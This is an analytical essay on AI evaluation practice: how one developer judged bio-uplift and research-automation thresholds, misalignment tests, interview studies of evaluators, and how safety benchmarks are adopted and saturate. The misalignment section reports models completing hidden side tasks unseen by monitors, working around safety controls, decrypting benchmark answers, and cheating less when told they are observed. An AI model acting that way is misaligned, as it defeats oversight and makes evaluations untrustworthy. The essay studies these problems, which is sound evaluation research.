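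Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. It regards the automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" and relied heavily on human experts' judgement. The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody in either group gave it a 4. With so much disagreement between experts, a small panel could easily miss a modest difference between two models.

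The team exercise gave evidence for the opposite view. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner, Frontier Design Group, that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap.

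That sounds close to the CB-2 definition, but five teams is a very small sample. The specialists also weren't among the handful of world-leading experts the threshold describes, and planning a defence doesn't test whether a team could build and deploy a weapon.

Anthropic based its verdict on four weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreadings of the literature and poor technical calibration. It gave no score for any of them and did not say how mild they would have to be to stop being disqualifying. It also acknowledged that the version used for red teaming, which had its safeguards removed, probably showed some of these weaknesses more strongly than the released model. That difference would make the released model look safer than it is.

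Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, also fell short of CB-2, but objected to the method: "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." In that model's team exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a level set in advance, readers can't tell how worrying or reassuring these results are.

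Anthropic reasonably argues that its automated tests are bounded and carefully curated, and may miss both general improvements and the difficulties of real research, so a fixed pass mark on them would be somewhat arbitrary. But it could still set a threshold for the human evidence, for example by committing to treat a model as CB-2 if a given share of experts rated it 4.

Anthropic instead relies heavily on comparing each new model with the previous one. It compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, and then Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, noting that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Each comparison may be sound, but modest gains can add up to a large one over several releases without any single release looking alarming.

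The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had also changed its CB-2 threshold from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant actors significant uplift, but found that they didn't meet the new threshold. The new wording is more specific and gives testers a clearer target, but the same evidence might have led to the opposite verdict under the old wording, so the change may have mattered more than any test.

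### The test for a twofold speed-up

Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model could fully substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. For the second, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

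Anthropic bases its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its research staff mainly on the experience of staff who used the model in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. It also uses CoBench, an internal test that gives the model the company's code, logs and messages from a past moment and asks it to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model capable of replacing its research staff to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. This is one of the few places where the company names a score that would count against its conclusion.

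Anthropic gave staff impressions more weight than the CoBench benchmark when the two disagreed. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, but staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the score might be an artefact, perhaps because the model ran shorter investigations.

Acceleration is harder to measure. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single index and looks for a change in its slope. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% confidence interval 158.20 to 169.00), only 1.25 points above Opus 5. An index this imprecise can show a trend over many releases but is of little use for judging one model. Anthropic also has internal measures of research speed, but it redacted many of them from the public risk report and acknowledged that they lag behind events.

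Staff surveys don't solve the problem, because they measure individual productivity rather than the pace of research. Technical staff at Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it sped up overall progress less than twofold. Both figures could be right. If AI makes half of a researcher's work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when staff work faster.

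Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the newer code was similar in quality and verbosity to the older code. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, the estimate is of researchers' output, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress.

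In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement partly on later evidence, including its own tests. It writes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it also had access to redacted passages and to answers to more than two dozen questions.

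As the models improved, METR came to depend more on evidence from the company it was assessing. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. For Mythos 5.1, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and supplemented this with a few tests of its own. A shortage of hard enough tests probably contributed to this shift.

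The statement in the Mythos 5.2 card has further limits. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The observations date from 23 September. METR published a broader assessment on 5 November, using much more internal information. Mowshowitz summarised its estimate of the acceleration as roughly 1.9 times and potentially up to three. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after that assessment without applying the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz strongly disputed.

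On 10 November, however, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy covers both expected and observed acceleration, so the two positions are compatible. But the final decision rested on a forecast, and the filing's explanation did not depend on a new test result.

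### Misalignment and the problem of evaluation awareness

Anthropic has no comparable numerical test for misalignment. It argues from eight claims and checks whether a new model weakens any of them. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. To test this, Anthropic gives a model a hidden side task and sees whether it can complete it without a monitoring model noticing. On one such test, LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended thinking and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor in use at its release. Anthropic concluded that the claim had not become significantly weaker, partly because its monitoring had improved.

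Incidents during testing led to the largest recent change in Anthropic's risk assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic made the change even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also described restarting its internal cyber evaluations with new protective measures. It added these measures because the tests themselves had become hazardous.

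Another difficulty for behavioural tests is evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than in ordinary use, the results will be too reassuring. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing this awareness in experiments increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic described cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A score obtained this way overstates the model's search skill, although it reveals a different skill.

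Evaluators first checked whether models wrote that they might be in a test. This measure became less useful with Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports Anthropic's finding that the model wrote this less often than its predecessor but could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview findings, reports that this method detected unstated suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

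In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reported that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness on a ten-point scale, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator model reviews each transcript using tools that read the audited model's internal activity, and a judge model assigns the score. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the audited model made.

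The 43% therefore refers to more than private suspicion, but it doesn't measure whether the choices became better or worse. cheema objected that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, which matters a good deal when interpreting an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all transcripts. If awareness doesn't affect misbehaviour, 2% is the right figure. If awareness prevents all misbehaviour in the 43% of transcripts where the model is aware, the rate in the other 57% is 2%/0.57, or about 3.5%. In that case, 3.5% would be a better guide to ordinary use, if the two groups of scenarios were otherwise similar.

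An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be much larger in some settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, then added a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice called the findings very tentative. They come from one task and one added line, which peralice chose because it had made the most telling difference in earlier experiments. Telling a model about a test also differs from letting it work out that it is being tested. But the experiment does measure the change in behaviour that cheema wanted Anthropic to report.

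So far, developers have responded to evaluation awareness more by adding measurements than by replacing tests. Anthropic still relies on the automated audit, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. For the case studies in one alignment study, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model hadn't voiced any suspicion that it was being tested, and acknowledged that this fell far short of solving the problem.

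Companies can address models' awareness of being tested more directly by using evidence from real use. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, OpenAI found far lower awareness in its production evaluations in December 2025 than in tests before deployment. Anthropic monitors its models during internal use, and caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in rare cases. But a new model has little history of use before its release. Anthropic acknowledged that, for this reason, its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5.

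## What developers and evaluators say in interviews

A company has to defend the choices it describes in a system card. Staff who talk to researchers anonymously have less to defend, and some give reasons that companies rarely put in writing. The fullest evidence from these interviews is about social impacts such as bias and energy use, with less about weapons or cyberattacks.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 release reports by model developers and interviewed ten people about the patterns they found. The ICML 2026 version compares the release reports with 248 later sources, most of them outside studies and leaderboards. The scores cover seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who label data and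 moderate content.

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A 0 means the report contained no evaluation, and a 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for the problem. A 2 requires a concrete result, and a 3 requires enough detail about the method to interpret it. On the two cost topics, a developer could earn a 1 by listing technical details, such as chip type and running time, from which someone could estimate the cost. The scores measure how much developers disclose, so a developer could test thoroughly, publish nothing and get a 0.

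### The gap between developers and outsiders

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. (The 2025 preprint, with 183 later sources, gave 0.72 and 2.62.) The gap is real, but the method exaggerates it. A release report gets a 0 for every topic it omits. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for each topic, so a study that omitted a topic didn't count towards that topic's average. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers from this search, which usually describe their methods in some detail.

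The 0.77 includes reports that developers published after release, which tended to be fuller. Release reports alone average about 0.56. Developers' most common failing is to leave a topic out altogether, and the release reports have nothing on 873 of the 1,302 possible entries (186 reports × 7 topics). As a rough correction, averaging only the 429 entries with some content gives about 1.7 (0.56 × 1,302 / 429). That is still well below 2.64, but it closes more than half of the gap between 0.56 and 2.64.

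The researchers also ran a regression that controls for the developer, its country, the type of organisation and the year. The estimated odds of a higher score on bias were about 38 times lower for first-party reports. The regression doesn't solve the problem, because it uses the same zeros.

Commercial pressure can't fully explain the omissions. Release reports from non-profits averaged 0.56, the same as those from industry, and academic ones averaged 0.77. Non-profits scored much higher than industry on environmental cost (1.33 against 0.59) but lower on unequal performance (0.25 against 0.70). One interviewee from a company suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources. That seems plausible, since non-profits usually have no product launch to protect. However, the sample contains only 12 non-profit models and 8 academic ones.

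### Reasons given for the omissions

The interviews took place in September and October 2025 and lasted about 30 minutes each. Five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, two for non-profits, two in academia and one for a civil society organisation. For each topic, the table lists the number of release reports with nothing on it and the interviewees' explanations. The explanation for privacy is the researchers' own.

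| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Explanation in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 93 of 186 | Companies fear for their reputation; measures are better developed |
| Environmental cost | 109 of 186 | Companies don't want to look bad; some data centres' locations are secret |
| Unequal performance | 121 of 186 | Less obvious to companies than toxicity |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 of 186 | Depends on context; politically sensitive |
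| Privacy | 154 of 186 | Reliable methods are lacking |
| Labelling and moderation labour | 171 of 186 | Little discussion; the workers are overlooked |

Third-party evaluators also focus most on sensitive content, which accounts for 1,388 of their 2,719 scores. An academic interviewee attributed companies' interest to reputation, saying that corporate risk managers understand the risk of toxicity but find bias and unequal performance harder to see. A start-up employee instead said that sensitive content was easier to measure because more work had gone into its data and metrics. Both explanations fit the scores, and they may reinforce each other if companies worried about their reputation pay for better metrics.

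An employee who works on model design at a US company said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The admission is believable because it reflects badly on the speaker's own employer. But if the interviewee meant the change of US government in January 2025, the remark doesn't explain the general trend well, because most of the decline in bias scores came earlier. The average score fell from 0.94 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.23 in the third. Meta scored 3 for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 for Llama 3 in April 2024.

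The average then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so the rise may just reflect which developers released models. Still, the latest quarter in Reuel and colleagues' data doesn't fit the decline in bias reporting they describe.

The decline in environmental reporting is clearer. The average score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. One company employee called the environment a touchy subject and said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing.

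The employee who talked about playing down bias also gave the most direct testimony about incentives, saying that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another company employee also mentioned regulation but said that testing helps a company make an informed decision about how much risk to accept. A company with that motive would test carefully even if it never intended to publish. Commercial incentives could therefore produce good internal testing but poor disclosure, and the scores can't show whether a company with poor disclosure tested well or didn't test.

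I think these statements are moderate evidence that such motives exist, but very weak evidence of how common the motives are.

The interviewers recruited people through their own contacts and showed them charts of the results before asking for explanations. Their question about barriers gave time, legal risk, harm to reputation or investors, and resources as examples, and the interviewees named much the same barriers. One of the researchers picked the quotations to give context to the numbers, so readers can't tell how many interviewees agreed with each one.

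Some of the testimony is also second-hand. The academic described companies' motives from outside, and the remark about the environment was about companies in general. Because the interviews are anonymous, nobody can compare an interviewee's account with their employer's scores.

### Topics that are hard to measure and topics that get low priority

Reuel and colleagues argue that developers rarely report on privacy or on labelling and moderation labour because reliable methods are lacking. They attribute the decline in environmental reporting to a change in priorities, since such reporting was once common and is therefore feasible. If they are right, better methods would lead to more reporting on privacy but would do little to increase environmental reporting.

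The scores for individual models support the environmental half of this argument. Meta still scored 3 on environmental cost for Llama 4 in April 2025, so a large developer could report it in full. Google scored 2 for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 and 1 for Gemma 3, but 0 for Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. Google releases Gemma's weights and keeps Gemini's private. It knew how to report this information but chose to do so only for Gemma. It may have wanted to hide how much computing power Gemini used, or Gemma's figures may have been too small to be embarrassing.

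An interviewee at a non-profit developer that rents its computing power said that some providers won't reveal where their data centres are, for competitive reasons. Without the location, the non-profit can't work out the environmental impact of the energy it used.

The argument is weaker for privacy. Google scored 3 on privacy for PaLM 2, Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5, and the data include 162 third-party privacy scores. Methods therefore exist for at least some privacy questions, so a lack of them can't explain all 154 omissions. Measurement difficulty seems even less likely to explain the omissions on labour. A developer can find out how many people labelled its data, where they worked and what they earned, and the study lists existing standards for judging their conditions. Low priority or reluctance to disclose looks like a better explanation.

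OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared between six months and a year and a half after release. These developers could do the work but didn't publish it at launch. They may have been short of staff before the release or preferred not to publish awkward figures while customers and journalists were paying attention.

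### Benchmark authors who don't use published benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people between November 2025 and January 2026 who build safety benchmarks. The four who worked in industry at the time said their safety evaluations had to inform real decisions, so they used red teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks.

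This fits the heavy use of private test data that Röttger and colleagues found in 2024. Developers still report scores on open datasets, but if the interviewees are typical, those scores matter more for the published document than for the decision to release. One interviewee took roughly this view, saying that corporations often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign" and that a bad score has no clear consequences.

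The interviews also help explain why old benchmarks stay in use without improving. One participant had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer had adopted it, and so had little incentive to maintain it. Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. The fifth assigns each dataset an expiry date, assuming that published questions soon end up in training data. Companies therefore have a good reason to write their own tests, but they rarely say which public ones they tried, so the people who build public benchmarks don't find out what to fix.

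Disagreement about what counts as harm is another obstacle. A participant who worked on mental health needed repeated training sessions and several rounds of annotation to get clinical experts to agree on labels. Another thought that much of the disagreement was genuine, because stereotypes differ between regions, and that a benchmark should record the range of views. A company testing its own product can avoid part of this problem by applying its own usage policy, but the resulting test, though it may suit the product, may be hard to compare with other tests.

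Five people recruited mainly through professional networks can't represent the industry, and Li and colleagues warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent. But the finding also has support from earlier interviews, described by Li and colleagues, that Hardy and colleagues (2025) held with people who use benchmarks in their work. Many of them considered benchmarks insufficient for making decisions, and often built internal tools that they found more relevant.

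### What readers ask for and what testers know how to do

If readers' demands shaped evaluation practice, developers would publish what readers ask for. Reuel and colleagues interviewed a separate group between February and April 2026 while designing *Evaluation Cards*, their tool for reporting results. The paper lists 12 participants, six in industry and four in government, but gives the number as ten in places. The interviewers asked participants what decisions they based on evaluation results and what information they lacked.

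Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to repeat a test, and every policy participant wanted to know who had reported a score. Developers still tend to omit basic settings, so readers' wishes evidently haven't been enough to change what developers report. The interviewees were also trying out a tool designed to address these concerns, which may have influenced their answers, but missing settings are also a common complaint in the research literature.

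Professional background may also affect which method a team picks. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) used interviews and a survey to ask why AI safety and ethics researchers undervalue studies with human participants. Some reasons were methodological. One expert called existing randomised trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Others concerned what researchers regard as proper evidence. Interviewees said many colleagues preferred uplift trials to other human studies, which the paper links to a preference for methods that suit quantitative optimisation.

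In the survey, researchers who study technology together with its social setting reported being held back less than researchers in other disciplines by uncertainty about methods and by a preference for existing datasets. So a team of machine-learning engineers might choose a benchmark because it is the method they know, even if they could afford a study with human participants. This habit resembles company convention, but it comes from the engineers' profession, so they would keep it when they changed employers.

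*Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study, finds that resistance, inertia and mediocrity affect how organisations carry out red teaming. Inertia is close to what the convention explanation predicts. These dynamics also mean that two companies can both report red teaming even if the quality of their work is very different.

### Interviews about dangerous capabilities

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report interviewees' views on uplift trials for chemical and biological risks. Most interviewees thought that participants in a trial meant to test safety should be trained in AI tools or already familiar with them. Many had seen participants use the model less than the researchers expected. A participant might not realise, for instance, that the model can help troubleshoot an experiment from a photograph. The trial could then find little uplift because participants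 used the model badly, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

Trials that aim to measure a model's maximum effect may also need a version of the model without safeguards, or may need to help participants get around them. This supports the explanation that limited access shapes outside evaluators' choice of methods. The interviewees were discussing how to design a trial, so their comments don't explain why a developer with full access would skip one.

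The findings on social impacts apply only partly to dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research from their scores because these mostly covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. The scores also poorly predict how much a company publishes on those subjects. Anthropic averaged 0.51 across the seven social topics, less than half of Meta's 1.18, but Anthropic's recent system cards have long sections on weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment.

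The division of labour between developers and outsiders may also depend on the risk being tested. Outsiders can test a model for bias with ordinary access, and many do. Tests for weapons risks can require hazardous information and models without safeguards, so outsiders are less likely to fill the gaps that developers leave.

The incentives are different too. The company employee listed product adoption, business metrics and regulation, but not safety frameworks, which give staff a reason to run a test that no customer has asked for. Commercial motives could still affect which test they run.

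Interviewers would learn more by asking about particular decisions than by asking about motives in general. For example, they could ask Anthropic's staff why the Mythos 5.1 card has no separate uplift trial results, who made that decision and which alternatives they considered, and then check the answers against internal documents from the time.

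## Which safety benchmarks researchers adopt and what peer reviewers ask for

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Citations and referees' reports avoid that problem, because researchers produce them in the course of their work. However, researchers rarely explain why they chose a benchmark when they cite it, and referees write mostly about what the author left undone.

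### Thirty-one benchmarks and their code

The most detailed evidence on how researchers adopt safety benchmarks comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into the text a model processes) and hallucination (plausible but false output). The team looked for every benchmark paper released on these topics between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and 1 November 2024. They found 31 benchmarks: 13 on hallucination, 12 on jailbreaks and six on prompt injection. For comparison, they took 382 other papers on the same topics from four curated reading lists.

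Two doctoral researchers then separately tried to run each benchmark's code on a server with four A100 GPUs. They gave up on any code that still didn't work after four hours of set-up and debugging. When their results differed, the better one counted. The work took more than 220 hours.

Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes, nine ran after fixes, three didn't run, and seven had no code. Chu and colleagues describe the 39% as a share of repositories and conclude that the other 61% needed modification. That is too harsh, because the 61% includes papers whose authors released only data or nothing at all. Half of the 24 benchmarks with code ran as supplied.

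The code that ran took about two hours on average, from the start of set-up to the end of the example script. The most common problems were mismatched software versions and file paths that didn't exist. Only five of the 31 benchmarks had a flawless installation guide, and only two had ethical guidance in the repository. One widely cited jailbreak benchmark stores 940 successful harmful responses, including phishing instructions, as plain text with no warning.

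Fixing broken code can also change the test. OpenAI's Python library, which 21 of the 27 repositories use, changed its commands in version 1.0, and six of those repositories had not been properly updated for the change. One tester rewrote the commands by following OpenAI's guide, while the other wrote wrappers around the old commands or patched the library itself. Both got the code working, but because such repairs differ, two papers that name the same benchmark may report results from slightly different versions of it.

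### What goes with citations

There is no central record of who uses which benchmark, so Chu and colleagues relied mainly on citation density, the number of citations (excluding self-citations) divided by days since release. The 31 benchmarks averaged 0.095 citations a day, or about 35 a year. The comparison papers averaged 0.114, which was not significantly different.

Dividing a paper's citations by its age in days stops older papers from looking more popular just because they have had longer to collect citations. But it treats citations as if they arrived at a steady rate. A paper with 10 citations after 50 days scores 0.2, and one with 60 after 600 days scores 0.1, even though the first may have had a brief burst of attention and the second may be in regular use.

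Citations are also a weak measure of use. A benchmark gains one citation whether a researcher runs it, criticises it or lists it under related work, and a company may run it before every release without adding any. Chu and colleagues also counted GitHub stars, which users give to repositories they like or want to find again. The correlation between stars per day and citations per day was only 0.47, so the two measures would often rank benchmarks differently.

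| Property of the benchmark | Relation to citation density |
|---|---|
| Highest h-index among its authors | Strong positive correlation (0.71) |
| Code that runs, compared with no accessible code | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Code that runs unmodified, compared with no accessible code | Higher (p = 0.005) |
| Code that needs changes, compared with no accessible code | No significant difference |
| Coding standards and maintenance | No significant correlation |
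| Publication at a leading conference, elsewhere or not at all | No significant difference (p = 0.072) |
| A co-author from industry | No significant difference (p = 0.834) |

An author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. The 0.71 is a rank correlation, so benchmarks with more prominent authors usually ranked higher on citation density. A benchmark's own success can't explain much of this correlation, because a single paper can raise an author's h-index by at most one.

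Prominent authors may attract attention whatever they publish. They may also make better benchmarks, since they can often recruit better collaborators, pay for more careful labelling and spot earlier which problems others will want to measure. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require an independent measure of benchmark quality, and they note that no widely accepted measure works at scale. They did find that prominent authors' code was no better by the usual standards, but tidy code is weak evidence that a benchmark has good questions or a sound scoring rule.

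Chu and colleagues found significant differences between benchmarks with working code and benchmarks with no accessible code, but not between code that ran unmodified and code that needed fixing, or between code that ran and code that didn't. Only three benchmarks had code that failed to run, so the study had little chance of detecting that last difference. Authors who release no code may also differ in other ways. Three of the four benchmarks without a repository were about jailbreaks, for example, and their authors may have been worried about misuse.

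The data make a strong link between coding standards and citations unlikely, but Chu and colleagues could easily have missed a modest one. With 27 repositories, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.38 to pass the usual significance test, and they used a stricter threshold because they tested many correlations.

Still, I'd guess that working code makes researchers more likely to adopt a benchmark. Chu and colleagues also surveyed 42 researchers with experience in language-model safety, and 32 said they typically spend less than two hours checking whether an optional repository is usable. Getting through the average benchmark's example took about two hours. A researcher with several benchmarks to choose from would often give up on a difficult one and use another, to save an afternoon of work rather than a large computing bill.

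### How reuse sustains itself

A popular benchmark also makes it easier to compare new results with earlier work. Suppose a researcher has a new defence against jailbreaks, and that ten earlier papers on defences report scores on benchmark A while two report scores on benchmark B. With A, the researcher can compare the new defence with ten others by copying numbers from the published papers. With B, they can copy only two and must run the other eight defences themselves to match that. If each defence takes two hours to set up, that adds 16 hours of work before the experiments begin. The researcher therefore picks A, which gives the next researcher eleven papers to compare against.

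A benchmark can come to dominate an equally good rival, even if nobody thinks it is the better test. In a simple model, two benchmarks start with one user each, and each new paper picks one at random, with probability equal to its share of past uses. Over many papers, every final split between the two is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of them ends up with at least three quarters of all uses. Real researchers pay some attention to quality, so this model exaggerates the role of luck, but it shows why popularity alone is weak evidence that a benchmark is good.

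Older research on datasets found the kind of concentration this process would produce. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that machine-learning researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. Koch (2023) later gave the sample as 43,140 papers. Koch and colleagues also described progress on benchmarks as "an important form of social capital", meaning that it helps decide how others judge a researcher. Researchers therefore have a career reason, as well as a practical one, to use the benchmark their colleagues recognise.

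The study ended before ChatGPT's release and the surge in safety benchmarks that followed, so it is better evidence of how the habit formed than of current practice. Developers' 2025 announcements included a few widely shared benchmarks and many that only one company cited. Both patterns can coexist, since a researcher can report one familiar benchmark for comparison and several unusual ones for other reasons.

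*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. It describes several ways a benchmark can become standard without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a team may release a new model and a new benchmark together. If the model becomes popular, other researchers cite the benchmark too, even if its creators chose it for convenience and never expected it to become a standard.

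For decades, researchers tested image processing on the Lena image, which came from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*. In the most credible account, a laboratory needed a picture and somebody happened to walk in with the magazine. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became a standard partly because a competition based on it was unexpectedly successful.

Eriksson and colleagues argue that once a benchmark is established, other researchers must routinely report results on it, even when a more specialised test would suit their work better. New benchmarks then struggle to attract users. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks by Ott and colleagues, which found that only a small minority became widely used. Many of the rest may have deserved to be ignored, so this finding doesn't prove that good benchmarks go unused.

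Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critiques, followed those papers' references, and included only papers mainly about benchmarks' shortcomings. Their review is a good source of mechanisms and examples, but it can't show how common each problem is, because researchers who found a standard benchmark adequate had little reason to write a paper that qualified.

They warn, drawing on an argument by Bao and colleagues, that researchers cite benchmarks useful for developing methods far more often than benchmarks designed for a particular real use. A jailbreak benchmark that helps academics compare attacks could therefore have a high citation density but be of little use to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

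### Saturation and what ends a benchmark's use

Even if reuse of a benchmark sustains itself, saturation could end it, because researchers can't use a saturated benchmark to show an improvement. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They drew candidates from 61 documents by major developers, which named 190 benchmarks in total, and from highly cited papers. They then added others to cover missing types.

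Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index is near 1 when the gap between the scores is small relative to SE, and it falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, meaning the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

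By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 90% and 88%. With the square root, the formula treats the benchmark as if it had 100 questions, so the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points and the index is 0.82, which counts as high. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.44 points and the index is practically zero.

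Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice. The benchmarks' ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of the study's five. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing benchmarks but poor for counting how many are saturated. It also doesn't measure whether the scores are high, so a benchmark on which five models all score about 40% would count as saturated even though the task is far from solved.

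Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference is not statistically significant. In a combined analysis of many properties, age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

None of this shows that saturation makes people stop using a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues advise creators to set retirement criteria in advance, but they did not measure when use ends. They found almost no relation between saturation and how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports (a correlation of 0.05). This does not establish that developers ignore saturation, because the count covers nearly four years of reports, and most of a benchmark's mentions could date from before it became saturated.

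Known faults don't seem to reliably end a benchmark's use either. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers in the key or overlap with training data. Many had appeared in at least five developer reports or attracted large numbers of citations. This fits the earlier evidence from Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU, where criticism caused no obvious collapse in use. However, some people may have used these 40 benchmarks before anyone found the problems.

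Researchers may also have a good reason to keep using safety benchmarks after they saturate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, argues that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. If every leading model refuses 99% of simple requests for help with a crime, the test no longer helps anyone choose between them. But if a new model refused only 80%, its developer would worry, and the test would reveal the problem with little effort. A saturated mathematics benchmark has less value, because its main use in an announcement is to show that one model is better than another.

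A benchmark might also fall out of use because its software stops working. This happens easily. Chu and colleagues found library problems in six repositories, and most of the benchmark builders in the earlier interviews had stopped updating their work. A popular benchmark has many users who can repair the code, but an unpopular one may have nobody, so software decay would mostly remove the alternatives to established benchmarks.

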